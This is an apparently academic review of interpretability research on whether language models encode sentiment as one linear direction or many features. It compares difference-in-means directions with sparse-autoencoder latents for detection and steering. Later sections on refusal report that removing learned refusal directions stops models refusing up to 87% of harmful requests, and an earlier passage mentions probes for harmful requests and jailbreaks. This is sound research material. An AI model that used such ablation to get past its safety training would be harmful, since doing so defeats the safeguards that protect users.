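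Coverage doesn't depend on which direction within the emotion space represents valence. In the example, coverage is 56%, but a valence axis along (0, 1, 0) would have a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with d. In the same way, the emotion space could cover about half of the sentiment direction even though the pleasant-minus-unpleasant direction was almost perpendicular to it. Removing the component that neutral texts share brought the pleasant-minus-unpleasant and sentiment directions much closer together but changed the coverage by less than 8 percentage points.

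Khan and colleagues then trained probes to classify sentiment from a text's eight emotion scores alone.

| Model and text | Eight emotion scores | Random seven-dimensional space | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 88.66% | 53.11% | 91.70% |
| 3B, tweets | 90.70% | 54.22% | 93.46% |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 81.88% | 63.08% | 89.11% |
| 3B, film reviews | 79.13% | 62.00% | 91.28% |

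On tweets, the emotion scores come within about 3 points of the full activation. On film reviews, they fall 7 and 12 points short. People often tweet about how they feel, whereas a reviewer can call a plot predictable without expressing much emotion, so sentiment in reviews may include judgements that the eight emotions don't cover. The emotion directions also came from Reddit comments, which are probably more like tweets than reviews.

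When Khan and colleagues removed the emotion space from the models, they had to allow for the size of the change. Full removal changed 4.7% of the activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for a random space of the same dimension. They therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion component,

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

and chose β for each text so that the change was as large as the one from a random space.

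Accuracy on tweets fell by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than with the random removal. These losses look small partly because the test removed only part of the emotion component. The average sizes imply a β of roughly 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, so most of the component remained.

Khan and colleagues made eight such comparisons, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. All four effects on tweets remained significant after correction, but the two in the larger model only narrowly (adjusted p-values of 0.042 and 0.048), and a second correction method gave ranges for those two that included zero. None of the four effects on SST film reviews remained significant. Khan and colleagues call the result exploratory because they had looked at the tweets before settling on the final analysis.

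They conclude that the experiment doesn't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. The emotion space contains about half of the sentiment direction, while a random space contains almost none, so removing the emotion space removes sentiment whether or not the model uses emotions to judge sentiment. A stricter control would be a space that covers as much of the sentiment direction but has nothing to do with emotion, such as one fitted on product ratings.

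### Moving along the axes

Steering shows that emotion vectors affect what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

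They then added an emotion vector at the tokens naming half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences beforehand.

A single valence axis would explain this pattern well, since each vector would shift Claude's choices according to how much valence it contained. But "blissful" and "hostile" differ in much more than pleasantness. A hostile activity might also hurt someone, and Claude's training as an assistant discourages such activities. The added vectors were also large, at half the average length of an activation, compared with at most a tenth in the study's later blackmail experiments.

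Sun, Yan and colleagues separated the axes more carefully by using Llama-3.1-8B's own ratings of 27 emotion words to fit a valence direction and a perpendicular arousal direction in the model. Each direction is a weighted combination of several principal components. The correlations with those ratings were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. With human ratings of 44,728 ordinary words, the correlations peaked at 0.71 and 0.23, so the arousal direction is much less reliable than the fit suggests, at least for words out of context.

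They steered the model's answers to neutral prompts and scored the text with a separate model on scales from 1 to 5.

| Direction added | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | negligible | −0.16 |

This is a more direct test than Du and colleagues' experiment on tone of whether a model can vary intensity and favourability separately. Steering along arousal made the text more intense without making it more positive or negative, as we'd expect if the model used these two axes rather than separate features for praise and complaint. But steering along valence in either direction also made the text more intense. People rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, and the scoring model may have learned to do the same.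 Alternatively, the steered model's axes may bend, as in the V-shaped layout.

### A shared cause or a summary

A first component that tracks valence could be a quantity the model computes and uses, or a summary of many emotion vectors that overlap for other reasons. Principal component analysis can't show which, because its results depend only on the dot products between the vectors.

Two invented models each represent six emotions. The first has general features for good and bad, plus a specific feature for each emotion. The second has neither general feature and builds each emotion from two concrete features. All the features have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

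| Emotion | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| joy | good + joy | company + success |
| relief | good + relief | safety + success |
| love | good + love | company + safety |
| anger | bad + anger | threat + injustice |
| fear | bad + fear | threat + loss |
| grief | bad + grief | loss + injustice |

In both models, two pleasant emotions or two unpleasant ones have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion have a cosine similarity of zero. The first principal component therefore separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions and explains 50% of the variance, and each of the other four explains 12.5%. In the first model that component is mostly good minus bad, but in the second it is an average of six concrete features, none of which is sentiment.

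Human ratings don't help here, since people would rate joy as pleasant whichever way the model represented it. The agreement between Claude and Gemma doesn't help either, because both learned from text in which company and success tend to occur in happy stories.

Evidence about the model's output is more useful. Khan and colleagues steered the two Qwen models along the sentiment direction and along a valence direction, the pleasant emotions minus the unpleasant ones with the neutral component removed. They measured how much steering along each direction changed the log probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". If only the sentiment direction affected the answer, the ratio of the valence direction's effect to the sentiment direction's effect would equal the cosine similarity between the two directions.

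| Model and text | Cosine similarity | Effect of valence direction | Effect of sentiment direction | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.72 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.99 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.66 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.93 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.60 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.67 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.55 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.52 |

The ratio is close to the cosine on film reviews but much higher on tweets, so on tweets the valence direction must also affect the answer through a part that the sentiment direction lacks. Both directions may be imperfect estimates of a single direction that the model uses, and about equally good ones on tweets. But the answer could also draw on several emotion features, which the two directions combine in different proportions.

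A direction derived from something other than emotional text would be stronger evidence of a shared cause. Hollowell describes a study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov that derived one from the rewards a model received in reinforcement learning. It aligned closely with the valence axis of emotion vectors (R² = 0.948) and was partly present before that training. Reward has no obvious connection to company or safety, so these results are easier to explain if the model already had something like a general good–bad axis.

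Even if a valence axis is real, it may not be the only one. Sofroniew and colleagues made separate emotion vectors for the person speaking in a dialogue and for the other person. The two sets had nearly the same internal geometry, with similar emotions close together, but the two vectors for the same emotion were almost perpendicular. It made little difference whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a character with an ordinary name. Claude therefore seems to represent the same emotional space at least twice, along different directions. In reviews, usually only the writer's own opinion matters, so a sentiment direction fitted on them could entirely miss the copy for the other person.

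## Which description detects and steers sentiment better

If either the direction or the dictionary were closer to how a model represents sentiment, we might expect it to be better both at detecting sentiment in text and at changing what the model writes. Researchers have often compared the two methods, but rarely on sentiment. Directions are usually better at detection, while the results for steering depend heavily on how researchers choose the dictionary's latents.

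### Film reviews as sparse codes

An informal 2023 experiment ran short IMDB reviews through Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, then compared a logistic regression trained on the activation at the last token with one trained on the latents of a public sparse dictionary. The regression trained on the latents was consistently less accurate.

Readers of the results found that the same two latents were active on every review at layer 2, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. This probably explains its poor accuracy there. It did poorly even on the reviews it had trained on, which suggests missing information rather than overfitting. In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active across the reviews, which is probably enough to preserve much of the activation's structure even if none of them represents sentiment. The dictionaries had also learned to reconstruct general text, so their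 training gave little weight to the differences between film reviews.

A sparse dictionary's latents can't contain more information than the activation, as Peng and colleagues point out, because the encoder computes them from it. They could still make that information easier to learn from, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They measured performance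 by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

With plenty of balanced data, they let validation scores pick the best method for each task. The dictionary probe was the choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
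- **Imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in the positive class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted text:** test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance in language.

Dictionary probes gave no improvement on average in the first two settings and did worse than logistic regression in the other two, even though their advantage was expected to be largest in these settings.

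In one of the shifted tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A latent that seems to represent praise could likewise respond only to English praise.

Six of the 113 tasks concern sentiment or emotion. Two use film reviews, three use tweets expressing worry, happiness or sadness, and one asks whether an Amazon review gave five stars. The Amazon task comes from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues list exact scores for the happy and sad tweets, using 128 latents:

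| What the classifier reads | Happy tweets | Sad tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.787 | 0.710 |
| Latents at the last token (about 68 active) | 0.730 | 0.652 |
| Latents at the last token (about 408 active) | 0.759 | 0.672 |
| Each latent's highest value in the tweet (about 68 active per token) | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Each latent's highest value in the tweet (about 408 active per token) | 0.853 | 0.746 |
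| Activations at all tokens | 0.851 | 0.777 |

At the last token, the raw activation beats the latents by 3 to 6 points. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the tweet raises the latents' score by 7 to 11 points, well above that of the last-token activation. But a classifier on the activations gains about as much from using the whole tweet (last row), so the latents' lead is not evidence that they represent happiness better than a direction does. With the whole tweet, the classifier ties with the best dictionary probe on happiness and leads by 3 points on sadness.

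That classifier is close to a single direction. It learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to compute a score from each token. On these tweets, one scoring direction with well-chosen token weights does as well as 128 latents.

The same pattern held across other tasks. Dictionary probes beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets when they also used the last token, and on 19.6% when they used every token. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used every token. These percentages correspond to one, nine and four of the 46 datasets in the published table, although the text mentions 60. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that the researchers were "initially tricked" several times by promising results that vanished once they found a stronger baseline.

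Better dictionary designs didn't clearly change the outcome. Across eight designs for Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version to nested dictionaries, results improved slightly with publication date, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for a different concept, harmful requests. They trained probes to detect such requests to Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

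A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new data. No single latent could fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks.

The team tested whether the dictionary lacked suitable latents because its training text didn't include the model's own conversations. Training it further on such conversations closed about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, which avoids choosing latents. On the new data, that probe was also significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction error must have contained some of the useful information.

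Smith and colleagues offer a further explanation that also applies to sentiment. The model may have no basic feature for harmful intent, in which case the dictionary is working as intended and the probe captures "a mix of tons of concepts". Or the feature may exist, but the dictionary failed to learn it. They can't tell from their scores which is true.

Because of these and similar results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They still considered the method useful for exploring unexpected behaviour and debugging datasets. Latents had helped them notice and remove formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned those differences.

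### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on the same concepts in *AXBENCH*. They sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma latents and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that contained each concept. Each supervised method had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. Some negative test examples were deliberately difficult, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

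For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added a vector to its activations. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector therefore scores zero if it produces fluent text without the concept or makes the model repeat a single word. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

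| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means beat the latents at both detection and steering, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the dictionaries' descriptions. Its lead at steering was modest, with wins in 58.7% of direct comparisons with the described latents, counting each tie as half a win.

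The latents did worse at detection mostly because the wrong ones were chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, the average AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But simple word counts did about as well, so vocabulary must make many of these concepts easy to spot.

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so even among single directions, the best one for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering towards it. As explained in the first section, the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the one the model adds to represent it.

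The benchmark doesn't report a separate score for sentiment. Its concepts are often specific words or topics, because automatic descriptions tend to miss more abstract ones. It is easier to tell whether an answer mentions a bridge than whether it has become slightly more favourable, so the methods might rank differently on sentiment.

### Were the latents badly chosen?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the latents did badly because most of them detect something in the input but have little influence on the output. They measured that influence by greatly amplifying one latent while the model processed "In my experience," and checking whether the tokens the latent promotes became more likely. In a sample of latents from every layer of two Gemma models, few scored well on both this measure and a similar one for detection. Latents in early layers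 mostly tracked the input, while those in late layers mostly affected the output.

One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. If latents steer better when they promote words related to the intended topic, the Gemma latent for complaints that promotes "unprofessional", also in layer 22, should steer better than the latent for recommendations that promotes fragments of code.

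Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as measured in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, as measured by Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with a strong effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, from AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
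| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents clearly beat difference in means, but the filter explains only part of the improvement. Filtering raised the latents' score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The unfiltered latents already scored much higher than in AxBench, especially at layer 31, so something else about the procedure must have differed. The filtered average also covers only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the difference-in-means average covers all 500.

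Results from 2026 leave the value of this filter uncertain. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared it on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with a new filter that uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. Averaged across strictness levels, the new filter scored 30.5% higher than the old one and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the old filter scored about 6% lower than no filter in this model. Even the new filter raised the score only from 0.140 without filtering to about 0.17, close to the 0.178 that AxBench reported for difference in means at the same layer.

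Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the problem was instead the automatic descriptions of the latents. They replaced these descriptions for latents in Gemma-2-9B with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent received a tag if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

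Removing the check on each latent's output had only a modest effect, so most of the improvement came from the accurate names or from the restriction to the best matches. AxBench gives some reason to think it was the restriction. It used labelled examples to find a latent for each given concept, and steering didn't improve at all. Jørgensen and Hansen could instead look for the concepts that their dictionary matched best. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but steering sentiment requires a good latent for sentiment. The LoRA score they compare against also comes from different concepts and layers.

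### One latent against a difference in means

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single latents with differences in means on formatting and mathematics in Gemma-2 models. He looked for latents that were among the most active only when the prompt included an instruction or worked examples. In the mathematics tests, he weakened the added vector with each new token, because adding it at constant strength led the model to write "Since Since Since". The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the results for an instruction or a single added word.

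| Task | Difference in means | One latent | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 |
| All lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 |
| All capitals | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K mathematics, 2B model | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| GSM8K mathematics, 9B model | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| SVAMP mathematics, 9B model | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

Neither method was better overall. The latent did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and mathematics dataset, but difference in means was far better at JSON. Xie found no suitable latent for getting the model to include a particular word, since nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction.

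The last column suggests that both vectors may have improved the mathematics answers mainly by changing how they began. In the smaller model, adding the latent had almost exactly the same effect as adding the word "Since" to the prompt, and in the larger model, adding the difference-in-means vector matched the effect of adding "First". A vector that makes reviews negative could work similarly, by making the model start with "Unfortunately" and continue from there.

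Only a few comparisons involve sentiment or emotion. Of those described earlier, He and colleagues' sentiment vector beat an ordinary difference in means, but its weights were trained for the task. Conmy and Nanda's single anger latent beat the full anger vector. On safer behaviour, AbsTopK's two-sided latents roughly matched difference in means. So latents can compete at steering, but no one seems to have run a large comparison on sentiment that gives both methods the same training data and tuning.

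### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. In their examples of success, the researcher is trying to find the concept. In one, researchers used latents to find what predicts whether people engage with a news headline. In another, researchers looked for what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be familiar, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts readers to headlines.

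Someone sorting reviews already knows they are looking for positive sentiment, so on this view a direction is the natural tool. A dictionary would be more useful for finding out what a model distinguishes within praise, such as whether it separates admiration from gratitude. Those distinctions are closer to the question of whether sentiment is one feature or many, but a list of interpretable latents doesn't answer it either, because the list depends on the dictionary.

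Such a list may also be incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If dictionaries for real models miss a similar share, the absence of a general sentiment latent would be very weak evidence that the model has no general sentiment feature.

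Simpler methods can make some of the same discoveries as a sparse dictionary. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation separated the two classes fairly well, because the AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw in the dataset by running a logistic regression over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. A dictionary still has the advantage of offering many candidates at once, often with descriptions attached.

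Opinion has shifted both for and against sparse dictionaries since Google DeepMind's announcement. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal of AxBench, but they also describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving. Smith and colleagues had left open a return to sparse dictionaries if researchers made progress on the core problems, and they singled out nested dictionaries as an encouraging sign.

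### Why a better score doesn't settle the question

A direction can beat every latent even if the model has no general sentiment feature. Suppose a model has ten perpendicular features for praise of ten different subjects. Each positive review activates exactly one of them, at strength 4, and negative reviews activate none. A unit vector along the sum of the ten directions gives every positive review a score of

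4/√10 ≈ 1.26

and every negative review a score of zero, so it separates them perfectly. A latent that matches one of the features exactly is active on only a tenth of the positive reviews and ties with the negative ones on the rest. Its AUC is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is barely better than guessing. Here the latent represents a real feature of the model and the direction doesn't.

Using more latents would close the gap, since all ten together separate the reviews as well as the direction does. On most of the 113 datasets, scores rose fairly smoothly as Kantamneni and colleagues gave the classifier more latents. We would expect this equally if each concept consisted of many features or if it were a single feature that the dictionary had split by subject.

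A real feature can also score badly because the labels measure something slightly different. One latent in a million-latent dictionary seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, yet its AUC on a standard grammar dataset was only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the sentences that seemed mislabeled, the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the dataset.

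Star ratings can also differ from the writer's opinion of the product. Someone who loved a book may give it one star because it arrived late. A latent that tracks approval of the book would predict the wrong rating for this review, while a probe trained on star ratings could learn that complaints about delivery lower the score. The probe would then predict ratings better but be worse at isolating the model's representation of the writer's opinion.

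High scores can be equally misleading. One latent separated three news categories from the rest with an AUC of about 0.99, but Neuronpedia's automatic method would probably have struggled to connect it with news.

The latent's description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it actually tracked text length. If unhappy customers wrote longer reviews, it could look like a good detector of negative sentiment.

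We can't infer the number of features from successful steering either. A vector that combines several features can push text towards praise as effectively as a vector for one feature, and a latent can do so by making a single opening word more likely. In AxBench, prompting steered better than any added vector, but an instruction to write positively is not a sentiment feature inside the model.

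## Tests that could tell one feature from many

Most methods for studying sentiment fix the number of features in advance. Differences in means and sparse dictionaries do this for the reasons given in the first section. Distributed alignment search does too because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the researcher has to choose the number of dimensions beforehand. Definitions can also fix the number. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) allows that a concept may correspond to several directions, but its formulas for measuring and changing a concept cover only a single direction.

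A useful test has to be able to give either answer. Four criteria come closer to this than counting vectors does.

| Criterion | Expected if sentiment is one feature | Expected if it is many |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | No rotation splits the sentiment activations into unrelated parts | Some rotation does |
| Separate control | Removing sentiment about films also removes it about restaurants | Either can be removed while the other stays |
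| Use by later layers | The output depends on one combination of the sentiment directions | Different outputs depend on different combinations |
| Description length | One score gives the shortest accurate description | Several features give a shorter one |

### Sentiment defined by pairs of words

All four criteria need a definition of the concept under test. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify it with counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Let γ(y) be the vector for word y in the model's output matrix. A concept has the direction g if every pair satisfies

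γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αg, with α > 0

The direction must be the same for every pair, though the length α can vary. A similar definition covers pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch". Park and colleagues proved that the direction for words works as a probe, and that adding the direction for contexts makes one value of the concept more likely without affecting concepts that vary independently of it.

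This definition only partly assumes a single direction, because it can fail. If "superb" minus "appalling" isn't parallel to "delicious" minus "disgusting", sentiment has no direction in this sense. But the definition can only show that sentiment has one direction or none, not that it has two. After a failure, a researcher could sort the pairs into film words and food words and try again, and the definition doesn't determine when to stop. The number of concepts therefore depends on which pairs the researcher groups together.

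Real differences are also never exactly parallel. In Du and colleagues' pairs of good and bad outcomes, individual differences had cosine similarities of only about 0.41 to 0.55 with the sentiment direction. Sentiment fails the strict definition there, but the pairs don't meet its conditions because they also differ in what happened. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises the related problem that a single pair can correspond to several concepts. "Delicious" and "disgusting" differ in approval and in whether the food makes someone feel sick.

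Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. With this, researchers could define praise and complaint separately instead of assuming they are two ends of one axis.

The 2023 paper also gives a reason to distrust cosine similarities. As in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, we can transform every word vector and compensate in the context vectors, changing the angles without changing the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore propose measuring angles in a way that makes independently varying concepts perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more general point that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

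Even with a better measure of angle, a right angle between the directions for approval of films and approval of food would probably be weak evidence that they are separate features. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicularity in both papers appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that the theory covers only the model's last layer.

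### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multidimensional feature is really several smaller features. They look for a rotation that divides the feature's coordinates, on the texts where it is active, into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes a and b statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names. It is also reducible if a and b are never active together, as with different breeds of dog. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

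Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of texts that fall close to zero along any single direction. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

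In one test, researchers sorted the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors, then scored the activations each cluster could rebuild. The clusters for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used such circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer, and in early layers the effect was almost as large as replacing the whole activation.

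Researchers could run the same test on a cluster of evaluative latents. Suppose praise and complaint lie along the two arms of a V, as Choi and Weber found for positive and negative emotions. Every text on the praise arm then has a value of zero along the direction perpendicular to that arm. If half of the texts are praise, the mixture index is at least 0.5, which would suggest two features. But if intensity and favourability are related in a way that no rotation can undo, sentiment would be a single two-dimensional feature, which one direction could not fully represent.

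The main weakness is that the result depends on the text as well as the model. Suppose a model has separate features for approval of food and approval of service, each equal to 1 or −1 and positive half the time. People who enjoy the food often approve of the service too, so the two features might agree in 80% of reviews, which gives a separability index of 0.28 bits. In a sample where they agree half the time, the index is zero, even though the model is the same.

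The shape of the data can also decide the result. A normally distributed cloud of points is always separable, however the model uses it, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. Projections onto a single sentiment direction lie on a line, which has no parts to separate, so a researcher who scored only those projections would always find one feature. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based".

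### Removing one sentiment and keeping another

The second criterion uses interventions. If a model has one sentiment feature, removing what it uses to classify film reviews should impair its classification of restaurant reviews about as much. If it has a separate feature for each, a researcher should be able to remove either one without removing the other.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied directions that affect whether a model refuses a request. Removing one in earlier layers weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition,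 and each affected refusal. But the researchers had trained the directions to have that effect, so the model may not rely on all of them in ordinary use.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trains a probe on true and false statements from all subjects, removes the probe's direction from the model's activations, and repeats. It then fits new directions to each subject separately using what remains. The first-stage directions were accurate on every subject, while the second-stage directions were more specific to their own subjects. A similar analysis of film, food and hotel reviews could find both general and specific sentiment directions. However, the order of the stages favours this result, because the first stage removes most of what the subjects share.

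A specific direction found this way may not represent sentiment. According to *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), features outside a concept's true subspace can still contain information about the concept if the two are correlated. For example, good films may get more detailed plot summaries than bad ones. A probe could then use that detail to identify positive reviews even after a researcher had removed the sentiment subspace. A test of separate control should therefore measure the model's own answers rather than what a new probe can recover.

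### The case of refusal

Refusal is the closest precedent, because researchers first described it as a single direction and later found more. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, to answer an incomplete question or to give professional advice. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

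Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on refusal. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but refusals of both kinds also rose together at lower strengths. The wording varied. One direction led the model to stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

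Removing the directions gave a different result. Joad and colleagues compared the 11 directions with one fitted on a mixture of all the kinds, counting how many harmful requests the model no longer refused.

| Model | Directions for one kind of refusal | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

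They take the success of the mixed direction as evidence of a shared core, and geometry supports this. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines, in equal parts, a shared direction and a direction of its own, and that all these components are perpendicular to one another. Any two of the 11 then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing one of them leaves half of the shared direction's squared length, while removing their average leaves only 8%. Removing the direction for a single kind of refusal could therefore fail even if that direction contained a large part of what all refusals have in common.

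The dictionary results fit the same account. A few latents were active across all kinds of refusal, and more were active for only one or a few kinds. But Joad and colleagues recorded the latents at the token just before the model's reply, so some of the shared ones may represent the coming refusal rather than a common reason for it.

If sentiment worked like refusal, a shared direction would determine whether the model treats a text as favourable, and more specific directions would determine what the text is favourable about. But praise of a film and praise of a meal need to converge only when someone asks for a rating, while different reasons for refusing always have to converge somewhere because every refusal ends in the same action. This limits the comparison.

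The research on refusal also suggests a control for studies of sentiment. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared two kinds of refused prompt with matched prompts that the models answered. At every layer, the two kinds of answered prompt were more similar to each other than the two kinds of refused prompt were, so the shared templates alone could explain the similarity between refusals. A study that compares film praise with restaurant praise should likewise check how similar neutral film and restaurant reviews are.

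### What later layers respond to

Two features can be separate in an activation but act as one in the rest of the model. The reverse is also possible. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have similar representation vectors if their probe vectors separate them.

Suppose a model adds f = (1, 0) for approval of a film and r = (0.8, 0.6) for approval of a restaurant. These have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but two later components can still separate them perfectly:

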